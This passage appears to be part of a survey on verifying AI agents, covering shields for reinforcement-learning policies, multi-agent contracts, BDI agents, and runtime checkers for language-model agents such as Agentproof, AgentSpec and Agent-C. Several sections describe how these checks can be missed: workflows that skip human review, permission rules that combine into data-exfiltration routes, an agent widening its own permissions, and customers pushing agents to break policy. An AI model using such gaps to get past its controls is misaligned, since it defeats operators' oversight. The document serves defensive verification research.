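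They also checked whether a policy always keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. For a network with two layers of 16 units, this took less than 12 seconds for each of four limits on the pole's angle. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the tool found an invariant for the strictest limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two looser limits, even though these follow from the strictest one. Of twelve checks on whether a pendulum eventually swings upright, three timed out and one took almost two and a half hours.

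The multi-agent test used two or four agents that try to cover landmarks without colliding. Each agent had two recurrent layers of 8 units. The test checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, or keeps returning to one, with time limits of up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the limit.

All these networks are tiny by current standards. The researchers also replaced the nonlinear equations of motion with piecewise linear approximations, so a proof covers the real equations only if the approximation error is accounted for. Networks with attention, the mechanism transformers use to weigh parts of their input, are even harder to verify because attention is not piecewise linear.

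### Blocking unsafe actions

If a policy takes too long to verify, developers can restrict its actions with a shield. This program checks each action before the agent performs it and blocks any that could lead out of a verified safe set of states. Developers calculate this set from a model of the environment. For a bidder with money m and open bids that total c, the shield could block every new bid above m − c.

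The safety proof concerns the shield and the environment model, so the network can be any size. The network can also keep learning, because the shield blocks the same actions whatever the weights are.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect of shielding in two small grid worlds. In the first, the shields allow a risk of 0.01 or 0.001 that the agent slips into lava. Agents with either shield had only a few accidents during training. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but kept having accidents throughout. In the second world, an opponent chases the agent. Its shield allows no risk, even against the worst possible opponent, and the agent learned to reach its goal while avoiding capture.

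Most shields require accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by estimating a range for each probability from samples and then assuming the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds with high confidence, not with certainty, and the shield becomes less restrictive with more samples.

Shielding is harder with several agents, because the safety of one agent's action can depend on what another does at the same moment. Suppose agents x and y share an account that covers one bid but not two. If each shield has to guard against anything the other agent might do, neither agent is ever allowed to bid. A central shield could let x bid while y waits, but it would have to control both agents during the auction.

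Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with promises. If y's shield enforces the promise "y never bids", x's shield can let x bid. More generally, a contract contains one promise per agent, and each agent may rely on the others' promises. This could easily become circular, so they check the whole contract at once:

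1. The promises together have to imply the safety requirement.
2. The checker starts with all states in which no agent has broken its promise.
3. It removes each state in which it can't give every agent a list of permitted actions such that all combinations stay inside the set. It repeats this until nothing changes.
4. The contract is safe if the initial state remains. The lists of permitted actions become the agents' shields.

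Each agent must also be able to work out its own list from what it observes. After that, the agents can stay safe without communicating.

In one of the six test environments, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, goes through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, its shield has to keep it out of the doorways, because a teammate might step off a plate. If the other two promise to stay on their plates, the runner can cross. In three of the six environments, separate shields for the safety requirement exist only if the agents can rely on such promises.

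To find good contracts, Adalat and colleagues searched up to 12,001 candidates in the largest environments and certified up to 390. While the agents train, a selection program tries the certified contracts and more often chooses those that bring high rewards. The program's choices do not affect safety, because it switches only between episodes and only to certified contracts. The agents may still be unable to achieve the best team behaviour if no certified contract permits it.

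*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses agents that each see only part of their surroundings. With its best shields, the agents had no collisions in the tests and still reached most of their targets.

### Particular opponents and any opponent

The proof that y stays within its budget used no information about its rival's policy, but whether y wins depends on the rival. Suppose y and z now take turns bidding openly, and z has just bid 100. Each time y outbids it, z gives up with probability 0.2 and otherwise raises the price by 10. Following its policy, y bids 110, then 130, then 150 if z keeps raising, so z has three chances to give up before the price reaches 160. The probability that y wins is therefore 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent.

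Once both policies are fixed, the auction is a Markov chain, so PRISM or Storm can compute this figure. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) uses this idea for trained agents that take turns.

If z can choose its actions freely, the checker has to consider every policy z could follow. The lowest probability that y wins is then 0, because z can keep raising the price. The 48.8 per cent figure is correct only for an auction against this particular z.

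"Any opponent" means any opponent that the environment model allows. The constraints for y's policy assumed that rival bids lie between 0 and 200. If z can borrow money and bid 300, someone has to repeat the check with a wider range.

Probabilistic methods can also show where a policy fails. Marzari and colleagues compare tools that map all the inputs for which a network's output is unsafe. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact tool took 6,352 seconds, while a tool based on sampling covered 90.5 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. Developers can use a map made by sampling to see where the policy needs more training, but not to prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

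### When agents keep learning

A proof about a network covers one set of weights. If further training changes the constant 150 in y's policy to 151, y bids 151 whenever its rival has bid at least 140, and the old proof no longer applies. Developers can freeze the weights before the auction, or they can check the policy again after every update if each check is fast enough.

If z keeps learning, y's environment changes even though y's own weights stay the same. Suppose z learns never to give up before it runs out of money. The probability that y wins falls from 48.8 per cent to 0. Each proof about y responds differently to further training:

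| Property | Assumption about z | If z keeps learning | If y keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| y never bids more than 150 | its bids lie between 0 and 200 | still holds | needs a new check |
| y wins with probability 48.8% | it follows its current policy | needs a new check | needs a new check |
| y never bids more than 150, with a shield | none | still holds | still holds |

Properties of the second kind are especially hard to verify when several agents learn at once, because the policies examined may be out of date by the time the check finishes. This is true even if the checker analyses all the agents' networks together, as Hosseini and colleagues do, since the result holds only for those networks.

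Checking each agent separately avoids some of this work but may miss failures of the group. Marzari and colleagues define one form of the problem in which a team fails if at least one agent can be led to an unsafe action, and ask when this definition is sufficient. It is not sufficient for the shared account, because each bid is affordable by itself and only the two together overdraw the account.

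### Learned parts inside BDI agents

An agent can combine learned and hand-written parts. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys BDI agents with learned components and sorts them by the part that learning replaces or supports: beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. This classification helps with verification because it shows where a proof has to allow for an unknown result.

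The simplest way to verify such an agent is to treat the learned component's output as arbitrary, like percepts that can arrive in any combination. In the auction, the results might be:

| Learned part | What it does | Still provable | No longer provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | reads announcements and reports whether x is behind | x asks y for money only if it believes it is behind | x asks only if it really is behind |
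| Desires | chooses which auction to enter | x stays within its budget in any auction | x chooses an auction it can win |
| Intentions | chooses between asking y and leaving | x does one or the other | x makes the better choice |
| Actions | sets the amount of a bid | x never overspends, if the program blocks bids it can't afford | the bid is high enough to win |

Only the properties that the hand-written part enforces by itself survive. The last row shows that this part may need an extra condition, which acts as a small shield.

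Treating the output as arbitrary can also be too pessimistic. In that case, developers can first prove a property of the network and then assume it in the proof about the agent. For example, bound propagation showed that y's policy always bids between 10 and 150, so the checker for the BDI program can ignore all other amounts. Developers must recheck the assumption whenever the network changes, but the proof about the BDI program remains valid as long as the assumption holds.

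Agiollo and Omicini warn against a trend they call eliminativism, in which developers drop concepts such as beliefs and goals because a single model seems able to do everything. They object mainly because this weakens the engineering of intelligent systems. Dropping these concepts also means that a specification can refer only to the agent's inputs and outputs, not to its reasons.

Learning can also change the plans themselves. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose a design for a Mars rover whose parts wear out. The rover keeps a description of each action's required conditions and expected results. If driving between two points keeps failing, the rover marks the action as unreliable and a planner looks for a replacement, such as another route. If there is none, a learning program writes a new description of the action, perhaps with a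 longer driving time, and the planner repairs the rover's plans.

Stringer and colleagues say the learning program cannot currently be verified directly, so they propose using AJPF to check the repaired plans before the rover continues. Because that check relies on the new description of the action, it can approve an unsafe plan if the rover has learned the wrong effects.

They hope to find conditions under which the rover can skip the new check, for instance when the replacement achieves the same results as the old action. Achieving the same results may not be enough to guarantee a safety property, because the rover can reach the right place by a dangerous route. They also accept that some machines should not try to recover this way. For a drone, a controlled stop may be safer than learning from another failure.

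## Agents built on large language models

A company can also build its bidder on a large language model. It gives the model an instruction, such as "buy the item as cheaply as you can and never spend more than 150", and a list of tools, which are functions for reading messages, looking up records or placing bids. At each step the model reads the text so far and writes more. If the new text contains a tool call, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text.

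### Why the checks for small networks do not carry over

Hosseini and colleagues' tool struggled even with tiny networks. Language models are harder to verify because they have billions of weights and use attention. They also run once for every token (a word or part of a word) they write, so a 500-token reply takes 500 passes through the network, each depending on the ones before.

Text inputs are also difficult to describe. For y's trained policy, the checker could cover every rival bid by letting r range from 0 to 200. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and no simple range contains only the ones that matter. A small change to a message can also reverse its meaning, as adding "not" to a sentence can, whereas bids of 100 and 101 mean nearly the same thing.

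Even with a fast enough checker, we would need a formula to check. "Never spend more than 150" is easy to formalise, but "sort out my refund" is not. We also can't check a language model's beliefs the way AJPF checks a BDI agent's, by looking up money(150) in its belief base, because the model has no corresponding entry. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with older knowledge-based systems, which have a "tell" operation that stores a fact permanently. A language model has no such operation. A fact in its prompt lasts only for the session, and retraining the model to change what it knows is expensive.

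As with other learned components, researchers treat the language model's output as arbitrary and verify the software around it. They can check the order of steps a developer has laid out, the agent's permissions, or each tool call before it takes effect.

### Workflow graphs

Many developers arrange an agent's work as a graph, in which each node is a model call, a tool call, a decision or a human review. For example, an agent might sort incoming emails into urgent and normal, draft a reply and send it. If the developer forgets to connect the draft for normal emails to the sending step, the agent stops after drafting the reply and reports no error. Tests that use only urgent emails would not reveal the fault.

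Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that finds such faults without running the agent. It extracts the graph from programs written with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK, four popular toolkits for building agents. To check the email agent in Spin, a developer would have to write about 60 lines of Promela by hand. Agentproof makes six checks on the extracted graph:

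- The agent can reach every exit from the start.
- It can reach some exit from every node it can get to, so it never circles forever with no way out.
- No node except an exit is a dead end.
- Every arrow that leaves a decision node has the label "conditional".
- Every tool node names its tools.
- The graph contains a human review, if the developer requires one.

The last check is weak because a workflow passes even if a person approves the greeting but not the payment. An optional version deletes all human reviews from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches the payment tool, some path avoids human approval.

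Agentproof can also check rules about order by turning them into automata. For the rule "authenticate before reading data", a suitable automaton has three states:

| Current state | After successful authentication | After reading data | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown user | Known user | Violation | Unknown user |
| Known user | Known user | Known user | Known user |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

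Suppose a workflow runs from Start to Greet, Authenticate, Read and Exit, and a developer adds a shortcut from Greet to Read for returning customers. The checker explores at most 5 × 3 = 15 pairs of a node and an automaton state. The shortcut leads from (Greet, unknown user) to (Read, violation), so the checker returns the path Start, Greet, Read. The graph also needs a separate branch for failed authentication, or the check will cover only runs in which authentication succeeds.

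Agentproof's rule language has no direct way to require that one event come before another. It has the form "if a happens, b must follow", and one example rule uses this form to require approval for software deployments. The rule therefore requires approval after the deployment. As Xavier and colleagues define the automaton, it reports a violation only when a second deployment begins without an approval since the first, so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval passes.

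Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, and ten lacked a human review that the rule required. The researchers wrote these workflows themselves and built in known types of defect, so the counts don't show how common such defects are in practice. Some of the ten workflows were so low-risk that a review might be unnecessary. The search found one violation that random test runs had missed. Checking the structure of an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

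The results depend on the extracted graph. In LangGraph programs, the tool identifies a human review by the word "human" in the node's name. It would miss a review called "manager_approval" and raise a false alarm. It could also count a step called "humanise_text" as a human review, which is worse because the tool could then fail to report that a real review is missing.

### Plans made during the run

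Some toolkits let a running agent add other agents or change which step may follow which. The earlier proof then no longer applies, and Xavier and colleagues say the graph must either stay fixed or be checked again after each change.

Many agents have no informative graph. If the model chooses every call, the graph is a single model node with an arrow to each tool and back. This graph allows every order of calls, so the authentication rule fails on the graph even if the agent always authenticates first in practice.

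A prover can prove more if the agent writes a program that makes the tool calls. ClauZ3 checks such a program before it runs and shows the user what it has proved, for example that the program emails nobody except Bob or spends at most $500. The user can approve these guarantees without reading every branch of the program. Each new program needs its own proof, and two programs that each spend at most $500 can spend up to $1,000 in total.

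### What a set of permissions allows

Permissions limit the agent whatever plan it makes. Suppose the bidder's company writes two rules for payments:

```
allow pay(to, amount, reason)  if to = auction_house and amount ≤ 150
allow pay(to, amount, reason)  if reason = "refund"
```

The company wants to be sure that no payment exceeds 150. It can use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, to look for a payment above 150 that the rules allow. The solver finds a refund of 10,000. If the company adds "and amount ≤ 150" to the second rule, the solver proves that no such payment exists. The proof covers infinitely many possible requests, which no set of tests could do.

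Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a tool of this kind for policies in its Common Expression Language, built on the solver Z3. Google released it because AI agents now write such policies and may fit them so closely to the existing tests that the policies fail on other inputs.

A solver can also compare two sets of rules. AWS describes a tool for its policy language Cedar that reports whether two sets allow exactly the same requests or the new one allows more. A company could run it each time an agent edits the rules, to check that the agent has not widened its own permissions. AWS says the tool raises no false alarms, because every violation it reports corresponds to a request that the rules allow. Agentproof can raise false alarms, because its graph may contain paths that the conditions at a decision node rule out.

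OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolation, combines proof with enforcement. A supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests and can allow reading from a service while blocking writing to it. It also keeps the real passwords and keys away from the agent. A separate policy prover checks whether the permissions stay within the operator's limits.

The prover added to OpenShell in March 2026 uses Z3 to look mainly for routes by which data could leave and ways for the agent to write where the policy was meant to allow only reading. Rules that look harmless separately can combine to create these problems. For example, one rule might restrict a web interface to reading, while another lets a different program connect to the same service without inspection. The prover checks a model of the permissions, so it can miss a route through a program whose abilities the model leaves out.

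Permission rules like these apply to each request separately, so a bidder that may pay up to 150 can do so ten times. To prevent this, or to enforce an order such as authentication before reading, the software has to keep a record of earlier calls.

### Checking each tool call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a language for rules that apply while an agent is running. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response:

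```
rule @large_bid
trigger  place_bid
check    above_limit
enforce  user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent places a bid, the software checks the condition "above_limit". If it is true, a person must approve the bid. A rule can also stop the agent, make it take a particular action, or prompt the language model to reevaluate its decision.

With these rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It completed 54.3 per cent of the safe tasks, compared with 58.6 per cent without them. The rules also caught over 90 per cent of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. Wang and colleagues had written them from descriptions of the risks in the test, which made the test easier to pass. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87 per cent of risky programs in unseen cases and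 prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

The condition "above_limit" is an ordinary Python function that a person or a language model has to write. If it compares the wrong numbers, the rule enforces the wrong limit. A proof that the function is correct would address this weakness. *VeriGuard* (2025) pursues safety through verified code generation.

Some actions need only a simple check. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a verifier for command-line instructions that checks whether the program exists, the command is grammatical, and the program supports the requested options. A stricter verifier refuses more valid commands, but an agent can recover from a refusal by trying again, while the agent may never notice a command that runs and does the wrong thing. The developer therefore sets a minimum level of safety and picks the verifier setting that meets it while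 allowing the most correct commands.

### How Agent-C enforces an order

The automaton for authentication can also run alongside the agent. Before each call, the software works out which state the call would lead to and blocks it if that state is Violation. But the automaton records only that somebody has authenticated. If Ann authenticates and then asks for Ben's order, the automaton allows it.

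Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C whose rules can refer to such details. Before the agent reads an order, an earlier call must have looked up a user, the lookup must have succeeded, and the database must list that user as the order's owner. An automaton would need a separate state for each user, so Agent-C uses logical formulas and Z3:

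1. The language model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C gets the facts that the rules mention from the database, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the record of the session and asks Z3 whether some continuation of this record satisfies all the rules.
4. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message.

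Agent-C checks possible continuations because some rules depend on later calls. For example, an agent that has just opened a file has not yet broken the rule "every opened file must later be closed". When the agent tries to end the session, Agent-C checks again with no further calls allowed. If the file is still open, the session ends with an error.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a session has followed the rules so far, it still follows them after any tool call that Agent-C lets through. This holds for any language model, because the proof relies only on Agent-C's check of each call. The proof assumes that the database functions return correct answers and that no other program changes the data in the meantime. For rules that require the user's consent, the researchers added a tool that the model calls to record it. The check therefore establishes that the agent recorded consent, but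 not that the user gave it.

Agent-C can return to an earlier point in an open-weight model's output and continue from there. For commercial models, it has to request the whole call again because their providers do not reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens. On airline tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, returning to an earlier point used 40 per cent fewer input tokens than requesting the whole call again.

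### How well the agents follow policy and finish the task

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy. The table covers the ordinary tasks. "Safe completion" means the agent finished the task and followed the policy throughout.

| Model and domain | Followed policy, without and with Agent-C | Safe completion, without and with Agent-C |
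|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, shop | 23.5%, 100% | 11.3%, 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7%, 100% | 12.0%, 39.3% |

The paper's headline figure, that GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, combines these 165 ordinary tasks with 34 in which the customer tries to make the agent break the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy only 23.5 per cent of the time when customers in the shop tried this. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may follow the policy more often without help.

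The proof predicts the figure of 100 per cent, so this result mainly shows that the implementation works. Safe completion is more informative, because an agent that refuses every request also follows the policy. Without Agent-C, GPT-5 broke the policy in 28.7 per cent of ordinary airline tasks, but adding Agent-C raised safe completion by only 4.8 percentage points. Most of the tasks in which GPT-5 had broken the policy must therefore have remained unfinished or ended with the wrong result.

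Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules. With the larger model, Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84 per cent conformance on ordinary shop tasks. Its safe completion rate on those tasks was 37 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for Agent-C. On airline tasks, AgentSpec's safe completion rate was slightly higher than Agent-C's, at 39 per cent to 36. The checks lengthened an average ordinary task with this model from 333 seconds to 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C.

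### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, had much less success on the same benchmark with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In their safest design, the model plans a step, proposes an action and then judges its own proposal using a different prompt that includes the safety rules. If it rejects the proposal, it can try again up to three times.

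This checker blocked up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they reached unsafe results in other ways. The checks also doubled or nearly tripled the tokens each task required, an increase called the "verifier tax".

It would be wrong to conclude that the checker made the agents useless, because they rarely succeeded safely without it either:

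| Model and domain | Safe completion without checks | Safe completion with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |

The 94 per cent figure is for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. With the checks, this model completed 21.5 per cent of the shop tasks, but a later audit found violations in nearly all of those it completed, so the checker must have missed much of what the audit counted. The interception rate also counts every rejected proposal, even if the agent goes on to break the rules. After three rejections, the software accepted the last proposal by default, which happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of the sessions with a checker.

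Model size alone doesn't explain why Agent-C did so much better, since Qwen3-8B is about as small as GLM-4-9B. Agent-C's solver applies the rules exactly and consults the database, whereas Sah and colleagues' checker is a language model that can misjudge a proposal. Agent-C also never lets a call through just because the attempts have run out. Apart from the checkers, Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer, while Sah and colleagues used a much weaker model, and the two teams counted violations differently. Without a test of both checkers on the same agents and customers, we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

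Both studies conclude that blocking a bad action is easier than finding a good one. Sah and colleagues recommend that when a checker rejects an agent's proposal, it also provide instructions for returning to a safe course.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of language-model agents. They consider checks made while the agent runs to be the most mature approach to enforcement, although the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, such checks reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. But the evidence is weak. Twelve of the 38 studies had a high risk of bias and only six had a low risk. For seven of the review's nine main claims, the certainty was "very low", the bottom grade, which means further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The evidence for the verifier tax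 comes only from the study by Sah and colleagues.

### Estimating risk from past runs

The checks described so far act only when the agent proposes a forbidden action. A monitor can intervene earlier if it has learned which situations tend to lead to one. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 sessions of its agent. The agent found the customer's record and finished safely in 950 of them. The lookup failed in the other 50, and 10 of those ended with the agent trying to read someone else's data.

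We can build a Markov chain from these counts. At the start of a session, the probability of a violation is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. After a failed lookup, it is 20 per cent. If the company tolerates a risk of up to 10 per cent, the monitor hands the session to a person as soon as a lookup fails. The ProbGuard system also relies on a learned Markov chain.

A guarantee from a Markov chain estimated from recorded sessions assumes that future sessions will resemble those sessions. A new model version, a different prompt or an attacker can change the probabilities. The chain's states must also include everything that affects what happens next. If the agent behaves worse after a second failed lookup than after the first, a chain with one state for both will underestimate the risk.

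Estimating the risk of a rare event takes a lot of data. If none of the 50 sessions with a failed lookup had led to a violation, the estimated risk would be zero. But if the true risk were 5 per cent, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing no violations in 50 sessions.

### Agent languages that call language models

A programmer can also limit what a language model can do by putting it inside a plan in a BDI language. *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) describes a library for ASTRA, a language in the AgentSpeak family. The library lets a plan insert the agent's beliefs into a prompt, send the prompt to a model and extract values from the reply.

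One example agent plays noughts and crosses. When it needs a move, a plan sends the model the board and a prompt for a row and a column in a fixed format. With small models from 2024, the agent consistently lost to a simple program that always takes the first free square, and it sometimes chose a square that was already full. A version with more elaborate prompts consistently beat the simple program at one point, but the same code started losing on a later day.

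Collier and colleagues did not verify these agents, but the program's structure would allow it. A checker can replace the model with an arbitrary choice among ten outcomes: the nine squares and a reply in the wrong format. It would then find a run in which the agent picks an occupied square. If the programmer makes the agent play the chosen square only when it is free, and otherwise play the first free square, the checker can prove that every move is legal. This proof would hold for any model, including one that plays badly. It is feasible because the plan reduces the model's text to ten cases.

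*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes Touba, a language that follows Probabilistic Agentic Programming, an approach to designing agent languages. In this approach, the program states which tools each agent may use, with what resources, and when a person must approve. In Touba, the language model can only propose actions, and a mediation kernel checks each proposal against the declared permissions, limits and approvals before any tool runs.

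Lo and colleagues prove that no response from the model can make the kernel allow an action that the declarations forbid. As with a shield, the proof doesn't depend on the model. It assumes that the individual checks are correct and that every action with an outside effect goes through the kernel. It doesn't cover what a tool does once the kernel allows it to run, or changes to the policy between the check and the action.

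They also compared five ways of building agents on seven business tasks with seven models, running each combination five times for a total of 1,225 runs. Agents that used Touba's native interface completed all 35 runs with each of six models and 30 of 35 with the seventh. Agents built with other frameworks sometimes did equally well, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore gives no evidence that Touba improves agents' performance, but it also shows no clear loss from the added checks.

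The proof applies to a mathematical model of the kernel. Lo and colleagues tested the actual compiler and runtime but did not verify them, so a bug in either could still let a forbidden action through.
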